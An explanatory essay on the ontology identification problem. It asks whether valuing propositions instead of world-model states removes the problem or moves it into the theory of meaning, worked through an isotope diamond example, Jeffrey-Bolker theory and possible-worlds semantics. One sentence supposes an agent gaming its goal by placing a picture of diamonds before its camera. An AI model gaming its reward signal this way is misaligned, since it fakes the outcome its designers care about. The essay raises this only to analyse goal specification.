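# Preferences over Propositions and the Ontology Identification Problem: Is the Problem Removed or Moved into the Theory of Meaning?

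## What is the ontology identification problem?

The ontology identification problem, studied in decision theory and artificial intelligence (AI), concerns what happens to an agent's goals when its picture of the world changes. An agent is any person or machine that acts in pursuit of a goal. It represents its surroundings in terms of objects, properties and states, and whoever writes down its goal normally uses the same terms. If the agent later adopts a better theory that doesn't include some of those objects, the old goal may no longer refer to anything. Ontology identification is the task of finding, in the new picture, the things the goal was about.

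Some decision theorists think the problem comes from attaching goals to the states of one particular model. They would instead attach goals to propositions, the things that people believe, doubt or hope for, because people keep many of the same beliefs when their theory of physics changes. Whether this removes the problem depends on what propositions are, and philosophers disagree about that.

### World models and utility functions

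A *world model*, which much of the literature calls an *ontology*, is the set of objects, properties and states an agent uses to represent the world. In the mathematical version in *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), the agent cannot directly see which of a set of possible states the world is in. The model gives the probability of each observation in each state, and the probability of each next state given the present state and the agent's action. The agent's beliefs are probabilities over the states, which it updates as it makes observations.

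The goal is a separate ingredient. A *utility function* assigns a number to each way things could turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If *S* is the set of states and *U* the utility function, the expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) × *U*(*s*), summed over every state *s* in *S*,

and the agent takes the action for which this sum is largest. The standard argument for describing agents in this way is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern: if an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy four conditions of consistency, the agent chooses as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function. The theorem begins from a given set of outcomes. Nothing in it tells an agent what to do on discovering that the set was the wrong one.

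Ordinary learning causes no trouble. Suppose an agent wants diamond and does not know whether a vault holds ten carats or twenty. When it opens the vault, the probability moves to one of the two states and *U* stays the same. But suppose the agent learns something that makes it replace *S* entirely with a new set of states *S*′, described in different terms. *U* then assigns no value to the members of *S*′, not even a low one, so the sum above cannot be computed. Levine holds the world model fixed and lets only the beliefs change, noting in passing that real agents also revise the model.

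The name *ontological crisis* for this predicament goes back to Peter de Blanc's short paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the goal is in effect about atoms. If quantum mechanics replaces the agent's classical physics, atoms are no longer fundamental or even clearly defined objects, and the new model may not mention them. The agent then has to work out what its goal means before it can plan anything. People go through something similar. *Ontological Crisis*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion takes place, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that motives that depended on that faith no longer make sense.

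One easy way to avoid the problem is to define the goal over the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever theory the agent holds. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, does this. It considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its inputs, and it maximizes the number arriving on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. For example, an agent that wants its camera to show diamonds can put a picture of diamonds in front of the camera.

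### The diamond maximizer

The standard illustration is an imaginary machine that turns as much of the universe as it can into diamond. *Diamond maximizer*, an article on the wiki Arbital, scores the machine by the total time that carbon atoms spend covalently bound to exactly four other carbon atoms. The example uses diamond because it looks easy to define, whereas human values are complicated. Nobody can yet write the program, even assuming unlimited computing power, which suggests that the complexity of human values is not the only reason they are hard to write into a machine.

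To show why, Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an agent called AIXI-atomic, whose programmers know about atoms but not about atomic nuclei. Every hypothesis the agent can consider is a simulated universe of classical atoms. All the hypotheses share one format, in which each atom is an entry with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bound to. The utility function is then trivial, since it just counts the entries of type 6 whose list contains exactly four other entries of type 6.

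The real universe is nuclear and quantum-mechanical, so none of AIXI-atomic's hypotheses describes it. When experiments start to give results that no simple arrangement of classical atoms would produce, the agent cannot conclude that atoms have parts, as a sensible chemist would, because none of its hypotheses allows this. The simplest remaining hypothesis that fits the data is an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation, and we can't predict what it would actually do.

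Letting the agent believe in nuclei does not help if the utility function stays the same. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a case in which the tool that finds carbon atoms searches the new model, finds only protons, neutrons and electrons, and reports no carbon. Every outcome under the well-supported theory therefore gets the same score. If the agent is 99.9999 per cent sure of nuclear physics, those outcomes give it no reason to prefer one action to another, so its behaviour depends entirely on the one-in-a-million chance that indivisible carbon atoms exist somewhere. Arbital concludes more generally that an agent behaves the same whether it assigns no probability to worlds made of quarks or assigns all of them the same utility. Either way, it acts as if it cared only about diamond made from fundamental carbon.

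### Unknown substrate and unknown representation

The same article separates two easily confused difficulties. *Unknown substrate* means that the programmers do not know what diamonds ultimately consist of. They can define a carbon atom as having a nucleus with six protons, and a proton as a bundle of quarks, but quarks may turn out to have parts too. *Unknown representation* means that the programmers do not know which of the ones and zeroes in the machine stand for diamonds, even if they know what diamonds are. A technical tutorial on LessWrong describes the first as an unknown territory and the second as an unknown map. If the programmers show the machine graphite and diamond and note which parts of it become active, they may locate its concept of carbon, but lose track of it the next day when the machine reorganizes its memory more efficiently.

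In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe the technical problem as finding a goal's ontology in a world model that may use a different one. They observe that locating atoms in a program that models atomic physics is different from locating them in a program that models quantum physics.

In practice, the unknown representation would probably cause trouble before the unknown substrate. A realistic machine would describe the world at many levels, such as wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and Arbital expects it to find a better way to represent diamonds long before it finds new physics. But the substrate matters more for the debate about propositions, because an unknown representation is chiefly an obstacle for someone examining the model from outside. An agent with perfect access to its own model could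 still learn that carbon atoms have parts and become unsure what it had wanted.

It seems obvious that people would want the agent to conclude at that point that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons (plus electrons) and a bond is "really" a sharing of electrons, and to carry on making diamonds. Arbital calls the problem of producing this behaviour *utility rebinding*, and reports that there is no candidate formula for it, good or bad. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) has since made some progress on a related question. It proves conditions under which one model's hidden variables must be recoverable from those of any other model that makes the same predictions. Levine calls this result "a first answer", but not every concept meets the conditions.

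A reader's comment on the Arbital article objects that the whole difficulty is an artifact of the toy example, since nobody would seriously define value by counting entries of type 6. The commenter argues that a capable agent would have *learned* what words like "diamond" or "programmer" refer to, and could use the same procedure again under a new physics. The commenter thinks it more likely that the agent's beliefs about what the words refer to would adjust automatically as its beliefs about physics changed, and says the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently reached much the same view.

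This is a fair complaint about hand-written utility functions, and most of AIXI-atomic's failures do come from a rigidity that no one would build in on purpose. But the objection assumes that the agent has beliefs about what "diamond" refers to, and that the new physics gives it reason to revise them in one direction rather than another. Something has to make that revision the right one, and a case with two concrete options shows how much can depend on this.

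### Two plans for making diamond

Suppose that before anyone knew about atomic nuclei, chemists gave an agent the diamond goal of making as many carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms as possible. The agent then discovers nuclear physics and learns that what it had called carbon atoms all have six protons in their nuclei but vary in their number of neutrons. These variants are called isotopes. About 99 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-12, which has six neutrons, and nearly all the rest is carbon-13, which has seven.

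The agent can carry out one of two plans. Plan A makes 100 carats of ordinary diamond, treated here as pure carbon-12. Plan B makes 130 carats of diamond from carbon-13. The goal is measured in atoms, and a carbon-13 atom is about one-twelfth heavier than a carbon-12 atom, so plan B makes 30 per cent more diamond by weight but only 20 per cent more by number of atoms.

| What "carbon" picks out | Carbon atoms in plan A | Carbon atoms in plan B | Better plan |
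|---|---|---|---|
| Any nucleus with six protons | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | B |
| A nucleus with six protons and six neutrons | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 0 | A |
| An indivisible atom of a certain kind | 0 | 0 | Neither |

Each row of the table keeps some of what the chemists in the story believed about carbon and gives up the rest. Modern chemists will want to call the top row simply correct, and Arbital builds it into the goal by defining carbon as any nucleus with six protons "and any number of neutrons". The chemists in the story did not have that definition. They believed that all carbon atoms behave alike in chemical reactions, that they all weigh the same, and that nothing can split them. Carbon-13 very nearly fits the first belief but does not fit the second, and no atom fits the third.

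*What is a chemical element?* (2017) defends the view in the middle row. It argues, against the recommendations of the international body that governs chemical names, that different isotopes belong to different elements. On that view, the periodic table is a table of isotopes. An agent could hold this view without being mistaken about protons or neutrons.

The choice is awkward because no measurement of the two piles would settle it. The agent may know the position of every particle in both and still not know which plan better serves its goal. It doesn't know what "carbon" stood for, and Arbital grants that answering such questions can involve a value judgement, as when people ask whether a chimpanzee counts as a person.

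### Propositions, possible worlds and reference

So far, preferences have attached to the states of a model, and discarding the model discards its states too. But a chemist in 1850 and a physicist today can believe the same *proposition*, that there is a diamond in a certain ring, and both can hope that it is true. Some decision theories, of which Richard Jeffrey's is the best known, attach preferences directly to propositions. An agent that wants it to be true that there is more diamond could perhaps keep wanting that through any number of revolutions in physics, without translating its utility function.

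Philosophers use the word "proposition" for whatever is true or false, for what people believe and doubt, and for what sentences mean (*Propositions*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005). David Lewis suspected that the usual conception was "something of a jumble of conflicting desiderata", in which case no single kind of thing could fill all three roles. Crawford surveys the leading theories with the same worry in mind in *Propositions* (2005).

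One theory identifies a proposition with a set of *possible worlds*. A possible world is a complete way things could be, down to the last particle. The proposition that there is a diamond in the ring is the set of all worlds where there is one, and believing it means taking the actual world to be in that set. Two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds express the same proposition, even if their wording differs. To apply this theory to the two plans, one has to say whether a world with a carbon-13 stone in the ring belongs to the set.

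Preferences could also attach to sentences themselves. Engel (1998), in *Propositions, sentences and statements*, notes that the term "proposition" sometimes just means a sentence. The object of a preference would then be a string of words, or its counterpart in the agent's internal code. The string "there is more diamond" stays the same when the agent's theory of physics changes, but the string alone does not determine whether plan B would make it true.

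Other philosophers think of a proposition as a structure built from concepts, somewhat as a sentence is built from words. The proposition that diamond is hard would contain the concepts of diamond and hardness. This view allows finer distinctions than sets of worlds do, because two structures can differ while being true in all the same circumstances. It also requires an explanation of what makes a concept of carbon apply to one isotope, or to both.

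Under each theory, the choice between the plans depends on *reference*, the relation between a term and the thing, kind or property in the world that it picks out. Philosophers distinguish reference from meaning in a broader sense, which includes what a person grasps in understanding the term. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus, yet someone can understand both phrases without realizing that they do. The chemists understood the word "carbon" well enough to run a laboratory, but nuclear physics then introduced several *candidate referents*, things in the new theory that the old word could be taken to pick out. Soares writes in similar terms that a machine that learns values from labelled examples must find the "referents of the labels" in its world model, and keep finding them as the model changes.

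An agent that values propositions may not need to translate its utility function, but its words or concepts must refer to something definite enough for it to rank plan A against plan B. A sceptic can therefore make the *relocation claim*, that valuing propositions turns ontology identification into a problem about meaning without solving it. Is this claim true, or does a theory of meaning supply something that a utility function over states could not?

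## How do preferences over propositions work, and why might they help?

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of choice under uncertainty, the best known at least among economists, separates the things an agent has beliefs about from the things it wants. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) puts both into a single collection of propositions. This matters for ontology identification because Savage's agent needs a complete list of states and outcomes before it can prefer anything, whereas Jeffrey's can start with whatever propositions it has opinions about.

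### States, outcomes and acts

In Savage's theory, *states* are features of the world that the agent cannot control and is uncertain about, such as whether it will rain. *Outcomes* are the good or bad things that may happen to the agent. An *act* is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of going for a stroll. Going without an umbrella assigns a miserable wet stroll to rain and a very comfortable one to dry weather, while taking an umbrella assigns a merely comfortable stroll to both. The value of an act *f* is

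*U*(*f*) = Σ *P*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)), summed over every state *s*,

where *u* is the utility of an outcome. Suppose the three strolls are worth −10, 10 and 6, and the chance of rain is 0.3. Going without the umbrella is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4, so the agent should take it and get 6.

Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability function represents its beliefs, and its utility scale is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. His proof requires the agent to have preferences over every function from states to outcomes, including absurd ones. If lemonade is better on hot days, then "I drink lemonade in hot weather" must be an outcome, and some act must produce it even in cold weather. The theory also requires an act that has the same outcome in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories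 of Rational Choice* asks whether any act could bring total bliss for everyone even in states where a meteor has wiped out the human race.

The line between states and outcomes is also hard to draw. One of Savage's examples of an outcome is a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that a swimmer may get cramp, and may then drown, so how good the swim is depends on how likely these events are. Broome accepts that people can usually draw a workable line in practice, and thinks complete possible worlds might serve as true outcomes. But an agent whose physics may be wrong would have trouble listing complete possible worlds.

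### One algebra for acts, events and outcomes

Jeffrey's agent has an *algebra of propositions*, a collection that contains "*A* and *B*", "*A* or *B*" and "not *A*" whenever it contains *A* and *B*. "It will rain", "I take an umbrella" and "I get wet" all belong to it, and each has a probability and a *desirability*. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true. Jeffrey understood desirability as news value, or how pleased the agent would be to learn that the proposition was true. By convention, a proposition that could not have been false scores 0, because it is not news.

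One rule ties the numbers together. If *A* and *B* cannot both be true, then

*U*(*A* or *B*) = [*P*(*A*)*U*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)*U*(*B*)] / [*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)].

Broome's example of a swimmer shows how to calculate a proposition's desirability. Let *A* be a swim without cramp, with probability 0.4 and desirability 10, and let *B* be a swim with cramp, with probability 0.1 and desirability −20. The proposition that there is a swim is "*A* or *B*", so its desirability is (4 − 2) / 0.5 = 4. Dividing by 0.5, the probability of a swim, turns the weights 0.4 and 0.1 into the probabilities of each kind of swim *given* that there is one, 0.8 and 0.2.

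The −20 is also an average, perhaps of getting cramp and reaching the shore (probability 0.099, desirability −10) and getting cramp and drowning (probability 0.001, desirability −1,010). If the swimmer hears that a good lifeguard is on duty, and the chance of drowning falls almost to nothing, the desirability of a swim with cramp rises to about −10 and that of the swim to about 6, even though the swimmer wants the same things as before.

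In the standard version, the algebra is *atomless*, meaning that the agent can divide every proposition except the impossible one into more specific propositions in this way. No proposition is a final outcome with a value independent of the agent's beliefs, and none is true in just one possible world.

A well-known drawback of news value is that an act can be good news without doing any good. In Broome's example, a player and her twin must each act nice or nasty. Each gets 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If they differ, the nasty one gets 7 and the nice one gets nothing. If the twins think so alike that they make the same choice nine times in ten, acting nice has a desirability of 4.5 and acting nasty 1.6. Yet the player cannot influence her twin, and acting nasty gets her more whatever the twin does. Broome replies that Jeffrey's theory is sound as an account of how good things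 are, even if it is a bad guide to what to do. This dispute is about which rule of choice to apply to propositions, and it leaves open whether propositions are the right things to value.

### What Bolker proved

The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the foundations. Bolker (1966), in *Functions resembling quotients of measures*, proved the underlying theorem, and Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, related it to Jeffrey's theory. It starts from an agent's preferences over an atomless algebra, leaving out the impossible proposition, and places four conditions on them:

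- *Ordering*: the agent can compare any two propositions, and its preferences never go round in a circle.
- *Continuity*: its preferences do not jump suddenly when a proposition changes by a very small amount.
- *Averaging*: if *A* and *B* are incompatible and the agent prefers *A*, then "*A* or *B*" comes somewhere between them. Someone who would rather visit one museum than another should rank "one or the other" below the favourite and above the rival.
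- *Impartiality*: a certain test for whether two propositions are equally probable gives the same answer however the agent carries it out.

An example shows how the test in the last condition, impartiality, works. Suppose *A* and *B* are equally desirable, at 5 each, and *C* is an incompatible proposition with desirability 20 and probability 0.2. If *A* has probability 0.2, then "*A* or *C*" is worth 12.5. If *B* has probability 0.1, then "*B* or *C*" is worth 15, because *C* makes up more of the mixture. An agent that is indifferent between the two mixtures must therefore think *A* and *B* equally probable. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result if *C* is replaced with some other proposition, better or worse than *A* and *B*. This condition is less obvious than averaging, as Jeffrey admitted when he wrote, "The axiom is there because we need it". Broome adds that one can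 explain the condition only by assuming part of the theory it is supposed to support, though he thinks the same is true of one of Savage's axioms.

If preferences meet all these conditions and the algebra satisfies a technical completeness requirement, there are a probability function *P* and a desirability function *U* that obey the averaging rule, such that the agent prefers *A* to *B* exactly when *U*(*A*) > *U*(*B*). The proof uses the product *v*(*A*) = *P*(*A*) × *U*(*A*), which adds up over incompatible propositions, as probability does. Desirability is then the quotient *v*/*P*, which explains the title of Bolker's first paper.

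The preferences do not determine *P* and *U* as tightly as they do in Savage's theory. Another pair represents the same preferences if

*P*′ = *cv* + *dP* and *U*′ = (*aU* + *b*) / (*cU* + *d*),

where *ad* − *bc* is positive and the constants keep every probability positive and the total equal to 1. For instance, let *A* have probability 0.4 and desirability 3, and let "not *A*" have probability 0.6 and desirability −2. Now multiply each probability by 1 + 0.2*U* and divide each desirability by the same factor. *A* ends up with probability 0.64 and desirability 1.875, and "not *A*" with probability 0.36 and desirability of about −3.3. As long as every proposition in the algebra originally scored above −5, the new numbers obey the averaging rule and rank everything in the old order. Yet *A* has gone from being less likely than not to being more likely than not.

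Savage avoids this looseness by requiring preferences over arbitrary gambles, such as one that makes tomorrow's weather depend on a coin toss. Jeffrey thought it an advantage that his agent never has to imagine such gambles. Broome notes that the looseness disappears if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. James Joyce removes it with axioms about which propositions the agent thinks likelier, and Richard Bradley does so by adding "if … then" propositions to the algebra.

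The theorem's assumptions matter more for ontology identification. The theorem starts from an algebra and an ordering of its elements, and it would still hold if those elements were regions of a square. Something outside the theorem must therefore determine which element is the proposition that there is a diamond in the ring.

### Tables on an equal footing with quarks

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, used this framework in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) to argue against what he calls *reductive utility*. On this view, the possibilities an agent has beliefs about are complete physical configurations of the universe, its preferences are a function from those configurations to numbers, and a computer could calculate that function to any desired accuracy.

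Demski points out that if an agent cares about beauty or consciousness in a universe of quarks, and its utility function receives only a description of the quarks, then the function must contain its own detectors for beauty and consciousness. AIXI-atomic, the imaginary diamond maker that counts carbon entries in simulated universes of atoms, has a utility function of this kind, and its detector breaks when the physics changes.

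His alternative starts from the agent, whose beliefs are about whatever it can think about. The agent infers both tables and quarks from its sensory experience, so neither has a privileged place in the algebra. The algebra also doesn't have to contain worlds. A world would be a maximally specific event, but perhaps the agent can always add another detail. An agent can evaluate events without evaluating any world, as long as the values satisfy the averaging rule. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have even an approximate utility function, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

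This is an advantage over AIXI-atomic. An agent that has never defined diamond in terms of atoms doesn't have to delete or translate "there is a diamond in the ring" when it learns that atoms have parts, although its beliefs about how diamonds relate to particles will change.

The computational part of Demski's argument is less persuasive. He considers an agent that gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. A program that searches the agent's whole future for a press will run forever if there is none, so no program can calculate this utility for every possible history. An agent that works with propositions needs only the probability that it will ever press the button. If that probability is 90 per cent, its expected utility is 8.

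Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied in a review of the post that this works only for convenient probabilities. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random and presses the button on day *n* if the program halts after *n* steps. The chance of any finite run of presses and non-presses is easy to calculate, but no program can compute the chance that the button is *ever* pressed. Demski later explained that he had combined three points for illustration: beliefs can attach directly to events, utilities can too, and uncomputable utilities then seem less strange. Only the first two matter for ontology identification, and Kosoy's example does not affect them.

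The claim that an agent can do without worlds faces a different difficulty. In Jeffrey's theory, every desirability mixes what the agent wants with what it believes, which is why the lifeguard made the swim more desirable. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, suggests separating the two by looking at the desirability of maximally specific propositions, which leave nothing to be uncertain about. But these propositions are effectively worlds. A defender who says that the agent's values survive a change of physics, while its desirabilities change with its beliefs, must explain what stays the same. This leaves open whether one can always rebuild a set of worlds from the algebra.

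### Rich and austere

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein give a more recent defence in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post of 4 February 2025. They want a theory that treats the agent as part of the physical world, and they derive two requirements from this. *Richness* requires the model to include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including those about itself. *Austerity* requires the model to include only events the agent thinks possible.

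Savage's theory violates richness because "I choose act *f*" is not among the states, so the agent has no probabilities for its own acts. It violates austerity because the agent must rank every function from states to outcomes, even those it thinks absurd. One such function brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent's choices are ordinary propositions, and the agent can leave out anything it considers impossible.

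Herrmann and colleagues separate the framework from the rule for choosing within it, so someone who thinks the twin should act nasty can keep the propositions and adopt a rule based on causes. They call the framework a useful starting point that does not solve every problem about agents that are part of the world they reason about.

Both requirements depend on what the agent thinks at the time, which limits their use when its theory changes. If a chemist is certain that nothing can split an atom, an austere algebra leaves out the proposition that a carbon atom has split. A rich algebra need not include isotopes either, if the chemist cannot yet conceive of them. Assuming that the algebra is atomless guarantees endless further detail, but not the detail a new theory needs. The usual justification for the assumption is that one can always divide a proposition according to how some coin would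 land, and such divisions would not give the chemist the concept of a neutron.

### Dividing an old proposition

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the framework to agents that discover new distinctions. In its example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both want it. At first, each considers only fighting over it or dividing it. Then they realize that they can divide it in different ways, and that both do well if the arborist gets the seeds and the baker gets the rind.

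In the formal version, the agent starts with a coarse algebra of propositions inside a larger one that contains every proposition it might come to consider. It divides an act *A* into "*A* and *B*₁" and "*A* and *B*₂". It may not know how it will value the parts, but its present value for *A* must equal the value it expects *A* to have after the division. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, an agent should expect to gain by stopping to refine its values before it acts.

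The discovery of isotopes looks like a case of this kind. Let *D* be the proposition that there is a new diamond in the vault, with desirability 10. The agent now learns that the diamond might be pure carbon-12 or pure carbon-13, and it gives these probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 if *D* is true. If it keeps the old value for *D*, the averaging rule requires

10 = 0.99 × *U*(carbon-12 diamond) + 0.01 × *U*(carbon-13 diamond).

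One solution gives both kinds of diamond a desirability of 10. Another gives carbon-12 diamond about 10.1 and carbon-13 diamond 0, so news of a carbon-13 diamond is no better than no news. The first solution gives an agent reason to choose plan B, the larger pile of carbon-13 diamond, while the second gives it reason to choose plan A, the smaller pile of ordinary diamond. Both solutions obey the rule and keep the agent's old value for *D*.

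The equation also assumes that a carbon-13 stone is one way for *D* to be true. If "carbon" meant only carbon-12, such a stone would belong under "not *D*". If it meant only indivisible atoms, *D* was never true of any stone, so there are no cases of *D* to divide. London and Mohseni model an agent that divides its options more finely within a single larger algebra. An agent that replaces its theory must also decide where its old propositions belong in that algebra.

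### Kosoy's two questions

Kosoy agrees with Demski that the ontology problem is real, and that it is more natural for an agent to specify its preferences in terms of human welfare or paperclips than quantum fields. But Kosoy concludes in the review that the Jeffrey-Bolker framework "only offers some hint of a solution at best". A full solution would have to explain which language the agent uses to build its propositions and how it updates their desirabilities after an observation. It would also need a proof that the resulting theory gives useful guidance. Demski hoped that logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to sentences, could meet these requirements, but Kosoy was not convinced.

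The question about updating has a partial answer. When Jeffrey's agent becomes certain that *E* is true, it rules out every way for *A* to be true without *E*. The new desirability of *A* is therefore the old desirability of "*A* and *E*", apart from a shift in the zero point. *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley, 2007) develops models of preference change along the lines of Jeffrey's account of belief change, which allows for uncertain evidence. But the simple rule for certain evidence works only if "*A* and *E*" was already in the algebra and already had a desirability. An agent that had never heard of neutrons had no desirability for "there is a diamond in the vault and its atoms have seven neutrons each", so it has to get one in some other way.

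The question about language is harder. If the agent builds all its propositions from the vocabulary of its best physics, it has to define diamond in that vocabulary, and it has the same problem as AIXI-atomic. If it also has "diamond" as a separate term, as Demski intends, it does not need the definition, but it does need a probability that the vault contains a diamond given that it contains a certain arrangement of carbon-13 nuclei and electrons. As with the two plans, no further fact about the particles would settle that probability, because the uncertainty is about what "diamond" applies to.

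Kosoy also denies that giving up utility functions is *necessary*, since Kosoy's own theory of agents, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps them and offers another answer to the ontology problem. So a defender of propositions cannot argue that there is no alternative, and has to argue from what propositions themselves contribute.

### The relocation claim as an argument

A sceptic can now state the relocation claim premise by premise:

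1. The agent's preferences attach to propositions, so it needs no utility function over the states of a world model.
2. The agent can go on valuing the same proposition after it replaces its theory of the world.
3. To choose between plans described in the new theory, the agent must judge how likely each plan is to make that proposition true.
4. This judgement depends on what the terms in the proposition refer to in the new theory.
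5. Neither the rules of Jeffrey's theory nor the new physics settles what those terms refer to.
6. Therefore the agent still has to find, in its new world model, the things its goal was about, and to do so it must answer a question about meaning.

The isotope example supports premise 5, because the averaging rule allows either set of values even though the agent in the example already knows the physics. The premise is limited to physics because other facts about the world, such as which samples were on the chemists' bench and how the chemists used the word "carbon", might fix what the word refers to. If a theory of meaning shows how they do, then the problem has moved, as the sceptic claims, but it has also been solved.

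If propositions are sets of possible worlds, premise 1 becomes harder to defend. A complete world looks much like a state in an enormous world model, so the agent may have a state space after all. The sceptic could then make the stronger objection that the problem never moved. A set of worlds also contains no terms, so premise 4 needs to be reworded to concern which set the agent valued.

If propositions are sentences, premises 1 and 2 are easy to accept because the words stay the same, but premise 4 is harder to accept. An agent might assign a probability to the sentence "plan B makes more diamond" using only its rules for reasoning with sentences, without ever considering what "diamond" refers to, so it might not make what the chemists wanted.

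If propositions are structures of concepts, which premise is in doubt depends on what a concept is. Perhaps having the concept of carbon includes knowing, at least implicitly, what it would apply to if atoms turned out to have parts. The chemists' concept might then already give a reason to choose one of the two plans over the other, and the argument would fail at premise 5. But if a concept depends on the theory around it, a physicist's concept of diamond may differ from a chemist's, and premise 2 is false. The agent's old desire would then have disappeared along with the old theory, so the agent would not be looking for its referent.

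## If propositions are sets of possible worlds, does a state space return?

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis identify a proposition with a set of possible worlds, which seems to bring back the fixed list of states that Jeffrey's agent was supposed to do without.

### Worlds as states

Bricker (1983), in *Worlds and Propositions*, reduces the view to three definitions. A proposition is any set of worlds. It implies another proposition if all its worlds also belong to the other. It is true at a world if that world is one of its members. Logical connectives then become operations on sets. "*A* and *B*" is the overlap of *A* and *B*, "*A* or *B*" is everything in either, and "not *A*" is everything outside *A*. Three worlds give eight propositions, and *n* worlds give 2ⁿ. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis (1941–2001)*, a proposition is necessary if it is true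 at every world and possible if it is true at some world.

If every set of worlds is a proposition, so is a set with only one member. Such a proposition settles every question. When there are finitely many worlds, Jeffrey's averaging rule makes the desirability of any proposition *A* an average over them:

*U*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*w* | *A*) × *U*(*w*), summed over every world *w* in *A*.

This is the ordinary expected utility formula, with worlds as the states.

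Jeffrey's atomless algebra leaves out the single-world propositions, so his agent has no attitude to any particular world. But if propositions are sets of worlds, as Broome treats them, the theory still assumes that there are worlds.

This is not obviously harmful. AIXI-atomic failed because each of its hypotheses was a universe of classical atoms. The set of all possible worlds also includes worlds of quarks and worlds of things nobody has thought of, so no discovery could force an agent to replace it. The chemists who wanted diamond could not have described a world that contains carbon-13, but on this view the proposition they valued already included or excluded each such world.

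Bricker holds that propositions exist independently of language and thought. "Propositions don't just go away if we lack the means to express them", he writes. He imagines a language that has names for fractions and decimals but none for a certain number *r* between 0 and 1. Its speakers can say that the tallest man who ever lives is taller than 0.4 metres, taller than 0.43 metres and so on, through every decimal that begins the expansion of *r*. But they have no sentence for the proposition that he is at least *r* metres tall, which is equivalent to all these claims taken together.

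So a possible-worlds theorist can easily explain how an agent could keep valuing the same proposition when its theory changes, which is premise 2 of the relocation claim. It is harder to explain what the agent is unsure about afterwards. Suppose it knows the position of every particle in a pile of carbon-13 stones. Then, for any set of worlds that differ only in how such piles are arranged, it knows whether the actual world is in the set. But it still doesn't know whether the pile is diamond. Stalnaker usually treats such ignorance as ignorance of which proposition a sentence expresses. On this treatment, the agent is unsure what "diamond" means, as the sceptic said it would be.

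Bricker also warns that his propositions are not quite the objects of belief and desire. Someone who wants the diamond in *her* vault *now* wants something that may be true for one person at one time and false for another person in the same world. A theory of preference therefore needs something like a set of worlds with a person and a time marked in each.

### How Stone's theorem supplies the points

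A defender of Jeffrey could avoid all this by following Demski in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* and refusing to say that propositions are sets of anything. But a theorem of the mathematician Marshall Stone shows that sets are always available. It concerns *Boolean algebras*, the algebras that obey the usual laws of "and", "or" and "not", and it states that every one of them has exactly the same structure as some collection of sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mathematics of Boolean Algebra* gives the construction, which takes four steps:

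1. Form every *complete selection* of propositions, which mathematicians call an ultrafilter. For each proposition *A*, a complete selection contains either *A* or "not *A*" but not both. If it contains *A* and *B*, it also contains "*A* and *B*" and everything that *A* or *B* implies.
2. Treat each complete selection as a point.
3. Match each proposition *A* with the set *S*(*A*) of all points that contain *A*.
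4. Check that the sets behave like the propositions. A selection contains "*A* and *B*" exactly when it contains both, so *S*(*A* and *B*) is the overlap of *S*(*A*) and *S*(*B*). Similarly, *S*(not *A*) is everything outside *S*(*A*).

We still have to show that different propositions match different sets. If *A* and *B* differ, at least one does not imply the other. Suppose *A* does not imply *B*. Then "*A* and not *B*" is not impossible, so some complete selection contains it. That selection is a point in *S*(*A*) but not in *S*(*B*).

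The smallest algebra that contains the proposition *D*, that there is a new diamond in the vault, has four members: *D*, "not *D*", the proposition that is always true and the one that is never true. It has two complete selections, one consisting of *D* and the always-true proposition, and the other consisting of "not *D*" and the always-true proposition. If *D* has probability 0.2 and desirability 10, then "not *D*" has desirability −2.5, because the probability-weighted average of the two must equal the desirability of the always-true proposition, which is 0. These desirabilities give a utility function on two points, one for each selection.

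An algebra with no most specific member works similarly. Holliday (2021), in *Possibility Semantics*, uses the example of an endless list of independent yes-or-no questions. Each finite run of answers leaves further questions open, so no proposition in the algebra answers them all. But an infinite string of answers, such as yes, no, no, yes and so on, still determines a complete selection. The selection contains every proposition that some finite part of the string makes true, such as "the first answer is yes and the second is no". These infinite strings are Stone's points, and at each one infinitely many propositions are true, none of which entails all the others.

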